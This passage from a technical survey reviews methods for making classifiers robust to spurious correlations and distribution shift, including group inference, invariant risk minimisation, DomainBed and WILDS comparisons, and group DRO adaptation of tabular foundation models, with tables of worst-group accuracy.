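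CVaR training has had mixed results. Yang and colleagues tested it on 12 datasets without any group labels. Compared with ordinary training, it raised worst-group accuracy from 69.1% to 75.5% on Waterbirds but lowered it from 66.4% to 48.2% on MultiNLI. Average worst-group accuracy over all 12 datasets was 57.8% with CVaR training and 59.9% with ordinary training.

### Learning from a first model's mistakes

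Group inference also starts from errors, but it usually fixes the list of suspect examples before the final training run. The best-known version comes from *Just Train Twice* (2021):

1. Train a first model in the ordinary way, with early stopping or other regularisation so that it does not memorise the rare examples.
2. List the training examples that it misclassifies.
3. Train a second model on all the data, multiplying the loss on the listed examples by a constant.

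Some earlier methods also used one model's errors to guide another, but they alternated between updating the two models, which tended to make training unstable. *Just Train Twice* avoids this by finishing the first model before starting the second. The developer uses a small validation set with group labels to choose the constant and how long to train the first model.

How well this works depends on how consistently the first model follows the spurious feature. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, calculate the proportion of its errors that come from the rare groups. Let ρ be the share of examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label, and let ε be how often the model's prediction departs from that feature. The proportion is

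$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}{\varepsilon\rho+(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

On Waterbirds ρ is 0.95, so rare examples are 5% of the data. If ε is 0.02, they make up 72% of the errors, about 14 times their share of the data. If ε is 0.10, they make up only 32% of the errors, and most of the extra weight goes to difficult ordinary examples.

Even a perfect list would not balance the groups, because it would contain 184 landbirds on water and only 56 waterbirds on land. Multiplying every listed example's weight by the same constant would leave the first group with over three times the total weight of the second.

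### Environments and clusters

Environment inference for invariant learning, or EIIL, divides the training data into environments, which are sets in which the spurious feature relates to the label in different ways. It looks for the division on which a trained reference model behaves most inconsistently. Suppose the reference model relies on the background. Making all its scores more extreme would lower the loss on photographs where background and bird agree, and raise it where they disagree. The division that makes this difference largest puts the two kinds of photograph in separate environments. A second model then trains on the inferred environments, using group DRO or a penalty for behaving differently across them.

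A method called XRM avoids the need for a first model whose training is stopped at a carefully chosen point. It trains two networks on separate halves of the data and looks for confident mistakes that each makes on the other's half, which it cannot have memorised.

Clustering methods infer groups from a model's internal features. GEORGE, an early example, clusters an ordinary model's features to estimate hidden subclasses of each label, then applies group DRO to them. *Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler test, which looks for examples that lie closer to the other label's centroid (its average feature vector) than to their own label's.

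Their theory uses labels of +1 and −1, a core feature equal to the label, and a spurious feature of size B that agrees with the label in a fraction ρ of examples. The centroids lie at

$$C_y=\big((2\rho-1)By,\ y\big)$$

A majority example is always closer to its own centroid. Leaving noise aside, a minority example is closer to the wrong centroid whenever B²(2ρ − 1) is greater than 1. When ρ is 0.95, B only has to exceed about 1.05. If strength means squared size, this is also the condition Fazla and Hashemi found for a spurious feature to dominate early training.

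Once they have separated the two groups, Li, Liu and their coauthors average the groups' means to estimate where the class would be centred in balanced data. They then learn a scaling of each feature that moves examples towards that centre. This suppresses the spurious features, and they refit the classifier afterwards. They report that the procedure takes a few minutes and improves worst-group accuracy by an average of 20% over ordinary training. If a class has no examples on the wrong side, the method cannot estimate its balanced centre and leaves it out when learning the scaling.

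### Trees and prototypes

Garg and colleagues build the inferred groups into the classifier itself, without using group labels at any step. Their neural classification tree first learns the ordinary labels. Training examples that it classifies correctly go to an "easy" branch for their label, and the others go to a "hard" branch. On Waterbirds, the network then trains again with four outputs, an easy and a hard one for each kind of bird. A prediction of either landbird output counts as "landbird". The process can repeat until the lowest validation accuracy among the predicted branches gets clearly worse.

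After one split, the hard landbird branch received 82% of landbirds on water, and the easy one kept 92% of landbirds on land. On CelebA, the hard blond branch received 73% of blond men, but the easy branch kept only 74% of blond women, who are far more numerous. If these rates held in the training data and the remaining women all went to the hard branch, women would outnumber men there by about 5,900 to 1,000. Garg and colleagues recognise this risk when one class is much larger than another. The tree's worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA.

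Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, infer environments from prototypes. After a short period of ordinary training, they calculate a prototype for each label, the average direction of its feature vectors. Each example x with label y then gets a margin

$$s(x,y)=\cos(\phi(x),\mu_y)-\cos(\phi(x),\mu_{\text{other}})$$

where φ(x) is the example's feature vector and μ is a prototype. A low margin means that the example looks unlike others with its label. The method splits the data at the median margin and trains further, with penalties for behaving differently on the two halves. It saves several versions of the network along the way, refits the last layer of each on group-balanced validation data, and keeps the version with the best worst-group accuracy there.

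In a set of Waterbirds test photographs, birds on the "wrong" background made up 68% of the low-margin half and 1% of the high-margin half. Only 5% of birds in the training data are on the wrong background, so after a median split they can make up at most 10% of the low-margin half. The inferred environments are therefore much less pure than real groups.

The table gives published worst-group accuracies from the comparisons by Garg and colleagues and Wang and colleagues.

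| Method | Use of group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 74.9% | 46.9% | 55.6% |
| GEORGE | None | 76.2% | 53.7% | not given |
| Neural classification tree | None | 88.0% | 86.1% | not given |
| XRM, then group DRO | None | 88.1% | 89.1% | 72.2% |
| *Just Train Twice* | Choosing settings | 86.7% | 81.1% | 69.3% |
| EIIL | Choosing settings | 78.7% or 87.3% | 83.3% or 81.3% | 67.0% |
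| ProME | Refitting and choosing settings | 93.1% | 89.3% | 78.7% |
| Group DRO | Training and choosing settings | 91.4% | 88.9% | 70.0% |

Most of these figures come from the methods' original papers, so the training conditions differ. The two EIIL figures for Waterbirds are 8.6 points apart, which shows how much these conditions can matter. XRM's result is the most striking. Without any group labels, it averages 83.1% over the three datasets, against 83.4% for group DRO.

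ProME averages 87.0%, against 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same access to group labels, the influence-based reweighting of Qiao and colleagues. Over half of that lead comes from CivilComments. ProME's controlled experiments suggest that the inferred environments contribute little to the final score. Wang and colleagues compared four versions of the first stage on Waterbirds, changing how they split the data or removing the penalty. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 68.95% to 81.15% before they refitted the last layer, and from 90.34% to 91.59% afterwards. After refitting, the version without any penalty did slightly better than the standard one. On CivilComments, refitting reduced the spread from 9.98 points to 0.34.

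Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from the group-labelled validation data. When Wang and colleagues refitted the last layer on the same Waterbirds features, worst-group accuracy was 92.5% using validation data and 73.8% using balanced training data. The difference was only 1.8 points on CelebA, whose smallest training group has 1,387 images, compared with 56 in Waterbirds.

### Which shifts do these methods fix?

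Yang and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison of 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, training over 10,000 models. For each algorithm and dataset, they tried 16 random combinations of settings, chose the one that did best on validation data, and retrained the model with those settings using three random seeds. Their hardest setting had no group labels in either the training or the validation data. Methods that need groups treated each class as a group there, so group DRO, for example, minimised the loss of the worst class.

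These are some of the worst-group accuracies in that setting:

| Method | CelebA | CheXpert | MultiNLI | Average of 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 57.6% | 41.7% | 66.4% | 59.9% |
| CVaR | 60.2% | 50.2% | 48.2% | 57.8% |
| *Just Train Twice* | 48.3% | 60.4% | 65.1% | 60.1% |
| Class-balanced sampling | 74.1% | 74.3% | 66.8% | 64.3% |
| Group DRO on classes | 68.3% | 74.7% | 64.1% | 64.5% |
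| Last-layer retraining on balanced classes | 73.7% | 75.8% | 63.8% | 66.2% |

*Just Train Twice* barely improved worst-group accuracy on average, and on CelebA it did worse than ordinary training. Its published result on CelebA is 81.1%, but the two experiments tuned the method differently and had different labels available. Class-balanced sampling raised worst-group accuracy by 4.4 points on average, though nearly all of that gain came from CelebA and CheXpert. In both datasets one label is much rarer than the other, so balancing the classes also helps the worst group.

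Yang and colleagues tested which part of a network needs correcting by separating the features from the final classifier and training each part either on the original data or with balancing. They grouped the datasets by their main type of shift. The table gives the change in worst-group accuracy, in percentage points, relative to ordinary training.

| Main type of shift | Balancing the classifier | Balancing the features |
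|---|---|---|
| Class imbalance | +11.9 | −0.2 |
| Spurious correlation | +8.1 | −0.3 |
| Attribute imbalance | 0.0 | +1.1 |
| Attribute generalisation | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Balancing the classifier helped a great deal with spurious correlations and class imbalance, but not when an attribute was scarce or when combinations of label and attribute were missing from the training data. If an attribute is scarce, the network may not have learned good features for it, and a new classifier cannot supply them. Balancing the features helped slightly with scarce attributes but not with missing combinations. Yang and colleagues conclude that ordinary training learns good enough features for only some shifts, which limits the case for last-layer retraining. Larger and more varied pretraining datasets consistently improved worst-group accuracy on images.

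### Choosing a model without group labels

Even methods that train without group labels usually need them to choose settings or decide when to stop training. Idrissi and colleagues found that choosing by average accuracy instead greatly reduced worst-group accuracy. Yang and colleagues later looked for a better substitute on six datasets. For each training run, they compared the stopping point selected using each measure with the oracle choice, which was selected using worst-group accuracy itself. The table shows how many points of worst-group accuracy were lost relative to the oracle.

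| Measure used to choose | CelebA | CheXpert | CivilComments | Average of 6 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | 5.0 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Mean accuracy over the classes | 4.4 | 1.3 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Overall accuracy | 18.6 | 30.9 | 13.7 | 15.0 |

Worst-class accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any label, so computing it requires only the ordinary labels. It works well when the neglected group makes up a large part of a neglected class. It can fail when the group is a small part of its class, as the imaginary Waterbirds classifiers from the first section show. The high-average classifier has a worst-group accuracy of 60%, and the high-minimum classifier has 88%. On a validation set with the training proportions, their worst-class accuracies are 93.2% and 92.7%, so selecting by worst-class accuracy would wrongly favor the high-average classifier. If the validation set has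 equal numbers of each bird on each background, as the Waterbirds one does, the figures are 77.5% and 90.5%, which correctly favors the high-minimum classifier. Worst-class accuracy is a good default, but it cannot replace varied validation data.

Models with high worst-group accuracy also tend to have low worst-case precision. A model's precision for a label is the share of its predictions of that label that are correct. On representative datasets, Yang and colleagues found a strong negative correlation between the two measures across the models they trained. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients are ill. One model detects 60 of them and raises 20 false alarms, so 75% of its positive predictions are correct. Another detects 85 but raises 135 false alarms. The second model has a worst-class accuracy of 85%, compared with 60% for the first, but only 39% of its positive predictions are correct,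 so a hospital might reasonably prefer either one.

### Two validation examples per group

Delzer and Bender found in an April 2026 study that the choice of model becomes unreliable when rare examples are scarce. They used nine versions of five image datasets. In all but one version, each rare group had only eight of the 800 training images and two of the 200 validation images. "Symmetric" versions had two rare groups and "asymmetric" ones had one.

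Delzer and Bender ran group DRO and last-layer retraining first with true group labels and then with inferred ones. To infer the groups, they made a heatmap for each image showing which areas had influenced the prediction, and clustered the heatmaps. This worked almost perfectly on artificial pictures of squares, where background brightness was the spurious feature. On faces with a watermark as the spurious feature, only 20% of the images assigned to one rare group belonged there. For four of the nine versions of the data, they could not obtain usable labels. Some clusters reflected other features, such as a black bar across tissue images or the background colour behind a face.

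Automatic clustering almost never produced usable groups, so the researchers drew the group boundaries by hand on plots of the heatmaps. They already knew what the spurious feature was, and they doubt that someone without this knowledge could repeat the result. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test data, first with true group labels and then with inferred ones.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | Group DRO | Last-layer retraining |
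|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8% | 50.3% / 49.0% | 4.8% / 5.0% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0% | 58.8% / 56.0% | 50.0% / 45.2% |
| Watermarked faces, symmetric | 7.3% | 4.8% / 40.8% | 34.1% / 18.8% |
| Tissue slides, asymmetric | 42.1% | 75.6% / 38.6% | 60.5% / 57.5% |
| Ovarian follicles | 48.1% | 66.7% / 59.3% | 70.8% / 66.7% |

Inferred labels usually gave worse results. The large exception was group DRO on watermarked faces, which did far better with bad labels than with correct ones. Delzer and Bender attribute such reversals to model selection. If a group has only two validation examples, its measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A model that is right 40% of the time on such a group has a 16% chance of getting both right, so a long search will probably turn up a model that looks perfect by luck.

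Validation scores were therefore generally too high, and sometimes led to the wrong choice of settings. One method removes the spurious feature from a chosen layer of the network. On the asymmetric blond-hair data, its validation accuracy was highest at layer 1, but its test accuracy was highest at layer 6. With inferred labels, another method's validation accuracy had no meaningful relation to its test accuracy on the follicle images. Group DRO gave steadier results than methods with many settings, probably because it had fewer candidate settings that could succeed by chance.

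Their most consistent method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, fills the rare groups with altered images. It needs an expert but no group labels. The method alters each image slightly until the network changes its prediction, and the expert then judges whether the correct label has changed too. If it hasn't, the method adds the altered image to the training data with its original label. Worst-group accuracy rose from 1.8% to 88.3% on the symmetric squares and from 40.6% to 67.9% on the asymmetric blond-hair data. In these experiments, a network trained on balanced data stood in for the expert, so the method had help that a developer may not be able to get. On the asymmetric tissue slides, the method lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender could not find out why, partly because judging the altered images requires specialist knowledge of tissue.

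## Can a model be made accurate under shifts absent from its training data?

Group DRO protects a model against changes in the proportions of its training groups, but it gives no guarantee for a hospital, camera or country absent from the training data. Researchers have sought one by training models to use only features whose relation to the label is the same in every training environment. This can work in theory, but it usually requires more environments than anyone has, and in large comparisons ordinary training has done about as well. Pretraining has not removed the problem either, at least for models that predict from tabular data.

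### Outside the mixtures

Group DRO's guarantee covers only mixtures of its training groups. Outside them, the resulting model's error can grow without limit.

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, give an example with three variables. X₁ influences Y, the quantity to predict, and Y influences X₂:

$$X_1 \sim N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad Y = X_1 + N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad X_2 = Y + N(0,1)$$

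The variance σ² is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. X₂ is close to a copy of Y in both, so ordinary training puts nearly all its weight on X₂. Group DRO does the same. Its solution is the best predictor for the environment with more variance, which gives X₁ a weight of 1/21 and X₂ a weight of 20/21. Another option is to ignore X₂ and predict that Y equals X₁. These are the mean squared errors of the two predictors:

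| Environment | Group DRO | X₁ only |
|---|---|---|
| Training, σ² = 10 | 0.93 | 10 |
| Training, σ² = 20 | 0.95 | 20 |
| New, σ² = 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.1 |
| New, σ² = 20, X₂ stuck at 0 | 38 | 20 |
| New, σ² = 20, X₂ stuck at 1,000,000 | about 900 billion | 20 |

The second predictor is the only one whose error stays bounded however X₂ changes, though nobody who expected the training conditions to last would choose it. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, minimising the error in the worst training environment amounts to minimising some weighted average of the errors across environments. Every weighted average over these two environments favours a predictor that uses X₂, so reweighting them cannot produce the second predictor.

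A group can also go unprotected when it is in the training data but is unlabelled. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.3 on each of three equally common groups, and another has losses of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9. Ordinary training selects the first model. Group DRO on only the first two groups selects the second, which triples the loss on the third group. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) proved in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* that any set of two or more groups contains at least one that is risky to leave out. When that group is omitted, either ordinary training already solves group DRO on the remaining groups, or some solution to it gives the omitted group a higher loss than ordinary training does. The result does not mean that every omitted group does worse.

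Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020), in *BREEDS*, tested models on kinds of example that were absent from training. They merged ImageNet's classes into broader ones, such as "bear" or "fence", and randomly split the original classes within each into two halves. They trained networks on one half and tested them on the other, which is like asking a network to recognise a Dalmatian as a dog after training it only on poodles and terriers. Accuracy fell by more than 30% in most cases, and refitting the last layer on the new kinds recovered only part of the loss. People lost little accuracy under the same shift, but their task was easier because they chose between only two broad classes at a time.

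### Features that work the same way everywhere

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) uses differences between training environments as evidence of which correlations may fail in new ones. Suppose 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on grass, and 90% in another. The link between cows and grass is strong, but its strength varies, which suggests that it may fail elsewhere. Developers usually pool and shuffle their data, which loses this evidence.

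IRM looks for features Φ on which a single classifier w is the best possible in every environment e. If R^e is the average loss in environment e, the objective is

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e} R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e$$

The constraint means that refitting w to any one environment would not improve it there. Checking this exactly requires solving a separate optimisation problem for each environment at every step. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use an approximation in which Φ produces the final score and w is just a number, fixed at 1, that multiplies it:

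$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e}\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big|_{w=1}\big\|^2\Big]$$

The penalty measures how quickly the loss in each environment would change if all the scores were scaled up or down. It is zero when rescaling the scores would not lower the loss in any environment.

Their test problem uses coloured handwritten digits. The label is 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9. The researchers then flip a random 25% of the labels, so the digit's shape predicts the label 75% of the time. They also colour each digit red or green, so that colour predicts the label 80% of the time in the first training environment and 90% in the second, but only 10% in the test environment.

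*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces each image to two bits, one for shape and one for colour, which makes the penalty easy to calculate. Colour is right 85% of the time over the pooled training data, so the best colour classifier has a score (the log-odds of its preferred label) of 1.73. The best score would be 1.39 in the first environment and 2.20 in the second. The two gradients are +0.087 and −0.087, so the penalty, which is λ times the sum of their squares, is 0.015λ. The shape classifier's best score is 1.10 in both environments, so it has no penalty. Its loss, added over the two environments, is 1.12, compared with 0.85 for colour, so of these two classifiers IRM selects shape only if λ is above about 19.

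If the groups are the two training environments, group DRO selects colour, because colour is right 80% of the time in the worse environment, while shape is right 75% of the time. It would do better with four groups defined by label and colour, because the test environment is a mixture of those groups. But that requires someone to know that colour matters and to record it. IRM needs only a record of which environment each image came from.

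| Classifier | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

This success depends on colour predicting the label more strongly in one training environment than in the other. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, points out that a spurious feature can look invariant if the environments don't vary it. For this reason *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies IRM to text classification, builds training sets in which the spurious correlations differ in strength. In another experiment with coloured digits, *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) divided its data into environments in two different ways. IRM did no better than ordinary training with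 either, although a classifier trained on grey images worked perfectly.

Real data rarely come divided into environments that isolate the spurious feature. *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025) identifies this as the central difficulty for the whole family of methods, since a developer has to define the environments before knowing what distinguishes them. It proposes choosing environments during training by adjusting a quantity such as an image's style or rotation. A developer must still decide which quantities can vary.

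### How many environments are enough?

Arjovsky and colleagues proved that invariance across the training environments extends to all environments when everything is linear and the training environments are varied enough. For inputs with d dimensions and features of rank r, the proof requires at least d − r + d/r training environments. With 100 dimensions, that is 100 environments for features of rank 10 and 52 for features of rank 50. In their experiments, two environments were often enough. They could not prove a similar result for non-linear models.

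Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out exactly when IRM succeeds in a simple model with unlimited data from each environment. Each example has core features, whose relation to the label never changes, and d_e spurious features, whose averages for each label differ between environments. If the input is a linear function of these features and there are more than d_e environments, IRM finds the best classifier that uses only the core features. With d_e or fewer environments, its solution relies on spurious features, and some classifier that uses only spurious features has a lower training loss than the best core classifier.

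With too few training environments, a combination of spurious features can appear invariant. Suppose two spurious features average 3 and 1 for positive examples in the first environment and 1 and 3 in the second, with signs reversed for negative examples. Their sum averages 4 in both environments, so if the noise is also the same, the sum passes IRM's test for an invariant feature. But predictions based on the sum fail in a new environment where the averages are −3 and −1. A third training environment with averages of 1 and 1 would have revealed the problem, because the sum there averages 2. A photograph could have thousands of spurious features, but few datasets come from that many environments.

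The non-linear result is worse for IRM. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a classifier that behaves almost exactly like the ideal one on the training data, so its penalty and loss are nearly as low as possible. In a sufficiently different environment, it makes the same predictions as an ordinarily trained classifier on nearly every example, and if the spurious correlations reverse there, its accuracy is close to zero. IRM's objective doesn't rule out this classifier unless the training environments roughly cover the possible ones. The proof doesn't show that training would find it. The same arguments apply to several alternatives to IRM, such as penalising the variance of the losses across environments.

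One reply is that a different algorithm can make better use of the environments available. Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, give a method that needs a number of environments proportional to the logarithm of the number of spurious dimensions:

1. Divide the training environments into small batches.
2. Using the first batch, find the largest set of feature directions whose covariance, for each label, is the same in every environment. Discard the rest.
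3. Repeat on the remaining directions with a fresh batch, until only as many remain as there are core features.
4. Fit an ordinary classifier to what is left.

A spurious direction may match by coincidence in one batch but is unlikely to match again in the next. Each round removes a fixed fraction of the directions and uses a roughly constant number of environments, so removing 1,000 spurious dimensions would take about ten rounds. In the same model, Chen and colleagues proved that invariant risk minimization (IRM) can still fail with 1,000 environments. Ordinary training can do worse than chance in new environments where the spurious correlations have reversed.

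The result is encouraging but depends on strong assumptions. The spurious features' covariances must vary randomly across environments, and the algorithm must be given the number of core features. Chen and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data and on digits with artificial background noise, so it is unclear how many environments a real problem would need.

### Ordinary training, carefully tuned

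By 2020 there were dozens of methods for making models accurate in new environments, but their inventors had tested them on different datasets, with different networks and ways of choosing settings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine of them using the same software, DomainBed. It includes seven image datasets, each with several environments, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of objects. DomainBed holds out one environment for testing, trains on the others, and repeats this for every environment. The researchers tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

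They also compared three ways of choosing settings. The first uses validation data from the training environments. The second holds out each training environment in turn and picks the settings that do best on the held-out ones. The third looks at the test environment, which a developer could not do in practice. These are some of the average accuracies over the seven datasets:

| Method | Training environments | Held-out training environments | Test environment |
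|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| MMD | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |

CORAL and MMD both train the network to give its internal features similar distributions in every environment. No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average under any of the three rules. Ordinary training beat the best previously published results on four standard datasets by 0.8 to 2.0 points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz credit this result to a larger network, stronger data augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as cropping and altering colours) and careful tuning. They note that other methods might also improve with the same care.

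Of the seven datasets, the coloured digits show most clearly how the choice of validation data affects the results. The scores average over all three choices of test environment, so they are not comparable with those in the original IRM experiment. When the researchers chose settings using the training environments, ordinary training scored 52.0% and IRM 51.8%. When they used the test environment, ordinary training scored 58.5% and IRM 70.2%. IRM can ignore colour, but settings that use colour score better on validation data where colour predicts the label well. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings.

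They also question whether the datasets are a fair test. It is not obvious why a network that has seen only photographs should recognise cartoons, and a developer who needed to classify cartoons would collect some. A tie on such data may mean there was little to gain.

Later evidence has not favoured IRM either. On a multinational registry of heart patients, Gourabathina and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 93.3% with ordinary training and 89.9% with IRM. The ProME penalty that made so little difference after refitting was also an IRM penalty. In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026), who helped invent IRM, described the evidence for it over ordinary training as limited. One reason he gives is that a label carries only a few bits of information, so many rules fit the same labels. The other is that the exact IRM problem is so hard to solve that everyone has had to use approximations.

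### Hospitals, cameras and satellites

The WILDS collection addresses the complaint about unrealistic datasets by including shifts that users of such models face in practice. The table describes three of its datasets, with figures from *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022).

| Dataset | Task | Training environments | Test environments | Training / test images | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
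| Camelyon17 | Find tumours in tissue slides | 3 hospitals | 1 hospital | 302,436 / 85,054 | Average accuracy |
| iWildCam | Identify animals | 243 camera locations | 48 camera locations | 129,809 / 42,791 | Macro F1 |
| FMoW | Identify land use from satellites | 11 years | 2 years | 76,863 / 22,108 | Accuracy in the worst region |

Macro F1 scores each species by combining the model's precision with the share of that species' pictures it finds, then averages the scores, so a rare species counts as much as a common one.

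The three shifts are of different kinds, and a remedy for one may not help with another. A new hospital stains and scans all its slides in its own way, so the change is systematic. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) took advantage of this by letting a trained model keep learning from its own predictions on unlabelled images from the new environment. Accuracy improved on the tissue slides but not on the satellite images, where the changes are more varied. Ordinary training has again been hard to beat there. In experiments reported in *Domain Generalization via Rationale Invariance* (2023), it had higher average accuracy on the satellite images than every method except the paper's own.

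By 2025, WILDS was also being used to test methods for fine-tuning pretrained models. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) uses the camera and satellite datasets to look for fine-tuning methods that improve accuracy on familiar data without losing robustness. Its description of the data differs from the one above. It lists 201,399 training photographs for the camera dataset and describes the satellite test set as covering 17 countries withheld from training, whereas the original test set covers later years in the same regions. FMoW scores from different papers may therefore measure accuracy under different shifts.

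### Accuracy before and after a shift

*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) documents that, across many models, accuracy after a shift often has a strong linear correlation with accuracy before it. Where this holds, the simplest way to raise accuracy in a new environment is to raise it in the old one. This helps to explain DomainBed's results, because the larger network and the augmentation were standard ways to raise ordinary accuracy, and they raised accuracy in new environments too. A method specifically for robustness has to make a model more accurate after the shift than ordinary models with the same accuracy before it.

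*BREEDS* reports a similar pattern. Networks that were more accurate on the kinds of animal and object seen in training also tended to keep a larger fraction of that accuracy on unseen kinds. They still lost a great deal of it, so accuracy on seen and unseen kinds can rise together across models even when every model does much worse on the unseen kinds.

The correlation is much weaker for the tissue slides. *Accuracy on the Line* found that models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95% at the new one, so a hospital could not use the old data to tell which of these models would work. Differences of this size remained after averaging each model over ten training runs. Pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the correlation, and strong augmentation reduced the spread without removing it.

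The coloured digits show how the relation can reverse. Imagine classifiers that follow colour in a fraction q of cases, chosen at random, and shape in the rest. Using the average of the two training environments, their accuracies are

$$\text{before}=0.75+0.10\,q,\qquad \text{after}=0.75-0.65\,q$$

Each point of accuracy gained before the shift loses 6.5 points after it. The real classifiers showed the same pattern. The one trained in the ordinary way on coloured images was the most accurate before the shift and by far the least accurate after it. Such a reversal occurs only when a feature improves accuracy in training but becomes misleading in use. If new environments make the task harder without reversing any correlation, the models that were more accurate before the shift should generally remain so.

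### What has pretraining changed?

With enough training data, a model might see every unstable correlation fail in some environment, and so need no special method to find the stable ones. Lopez-Paz treats this "scaling hypothesis" as the main objection to his own view. He answers that the world keeps producing new environments, so a deployed model will always receive some data unlike its training data.

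Tabular foundation models give a direct test of what pretraining does for the worst group. These networks learn from a huge number of tables in advance. Given a new table of labelled rows, such as bank customers who did or did not default, they predict the label of another row without any further training. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, tested several on five datasets, pairing the label with attributes to define groups. These are the results for one of the models, TabPFN-3, and for two methods without such pretraining:

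| Method | Mean accuracy over groups | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, a standard method for tables | 72.9% | 46.0% |
| GEORGE, which clusters features and applies group DRO | 72.7% | 62.9% |
| TabPFN-3 as pretrained | 73.8% | 47.9% |
| TabPFN-3 after ordinary fine-tuning | 73.9% | 48.0% |
| TabPFN-3 after group DRO adaptation | 79.3% | 72.6% |

Pretraining raised worst-group accuracy only about two points above XGBoost's, and ordinary fine-tuning added almost nothing. Four other pretrained models, including a newer version of TabPFN, had worst-group accuracies between 47.7% and 49.3%. All the tasks have two labels, so accuracy on the worst group was typically no better than random guessing.

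The adaptation needs no true group labels. It infers groups much as GEORGE does, but applies group DRO to only a very small part of the network. TabPFN-3 makes a prediction by comparing the new row with every labelled row. If k_i is the vector for labelled row i and u is the vector for the new row, the weight on row i is

$$\alpha_i=\frac{\exp\!\big(k_i^{\top}(u\odot s(u))\big)}{\sum_j \exp\!\big(k_j^{\top}(u\odot s(u))\big)}$$

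The probability of a label is the total weight on the rows that have it. The function s stretches or shrinks each coordinate of u (⊙ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate), which changes which rows count as similar. Kim and colleagues train only s, which has 8,320 parameters, or 0.016% of the model. In a simulation where each rare group made up 5% of the training data, a typical example from a rare group had 23% of its weight on rows from its own group before adaptation and 56% afterwards.

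The training objective affected worst-group accuracy far more than the choice of which parameters to train. Fine-tuning the whole model gave a worst-group accuracy of 48.0% with the ordinary loss and 69.0% with group DRO. So the pretrained features already contained much of the information needed to classify the rare groups, as with last-layer retraining on images. Some of the gain may come from balancing the labels, since every inferred group belongs to one label. On a sixth dataset, about income, the same adaptation raised worst-group accuracy by only 4.3 points.

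Kim and colleagues also used the income data to test a move to another US state, which changes the environment as well as the proportions. For this they tried a second form of adaptation, which guards against small changes in the inputs and against mixtures of the predictions that the model makes from different subsets of the training rows. The table gives worst-group accuracy before and after this adaptation.

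| Training data | Tested in the same state | Tested in another state |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 59.9% / 69.3% | Massachusetts: 61.6% / 73.8% |
| Massachusetts | 77.0% / 72.8% | Michigan: 71.9% / 70.5% |
| Michigan | 63.5% / 71.4% | Arizona: 59.1% / 71.4% |

The adaptation greatly helped models trained on data from Arizona and Michigan but harmed those trained on data from Massachusetts, whether they were tested in Massachusetts or in another state. Before adaptation, the choice of training data mattered more than whether the model was tested in the state it was trained on. In Michigan, worst-group accuracy was higher with training data from Massachusetts (71.9%) than with Michigan's own (63.5%). These transfers are also fairly mild, because the table's columns and the meaning of the label stay the same.

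For language models, researchers have started to build the environments themselves. *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (Cheng et al., 2026) studies distillation, in which a smaller model learns to reason from a larger one's output. Existing collections of problems are not sorted by logical structure, so Cheng et al. construct sets of problems that share the same structure and use each set as a source of environments.

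Lopez-Paz proposes looking for invariance when the model answers a question instead of during training. The model lists perspectives that might change the answer, such as those of three medical specialists looking at the same symptoms. It answers from each perspective and then extracts what the answers have in common, or declines to answer if they share nothing. Written reasoning could make this easier than it was for IRM, because an explanation that mentions only the water in the background reveals a shortcut that the label "waterbird" would not, provided that the explanation is faithful to what the model did. Lopez-Paz offers this as a sketch, without experiments. He also notes that the perspectives all come from one model, so they cannot expose an error that runs through its entire training data. Finding such errors would take other models, outside documents or real-world experiments.

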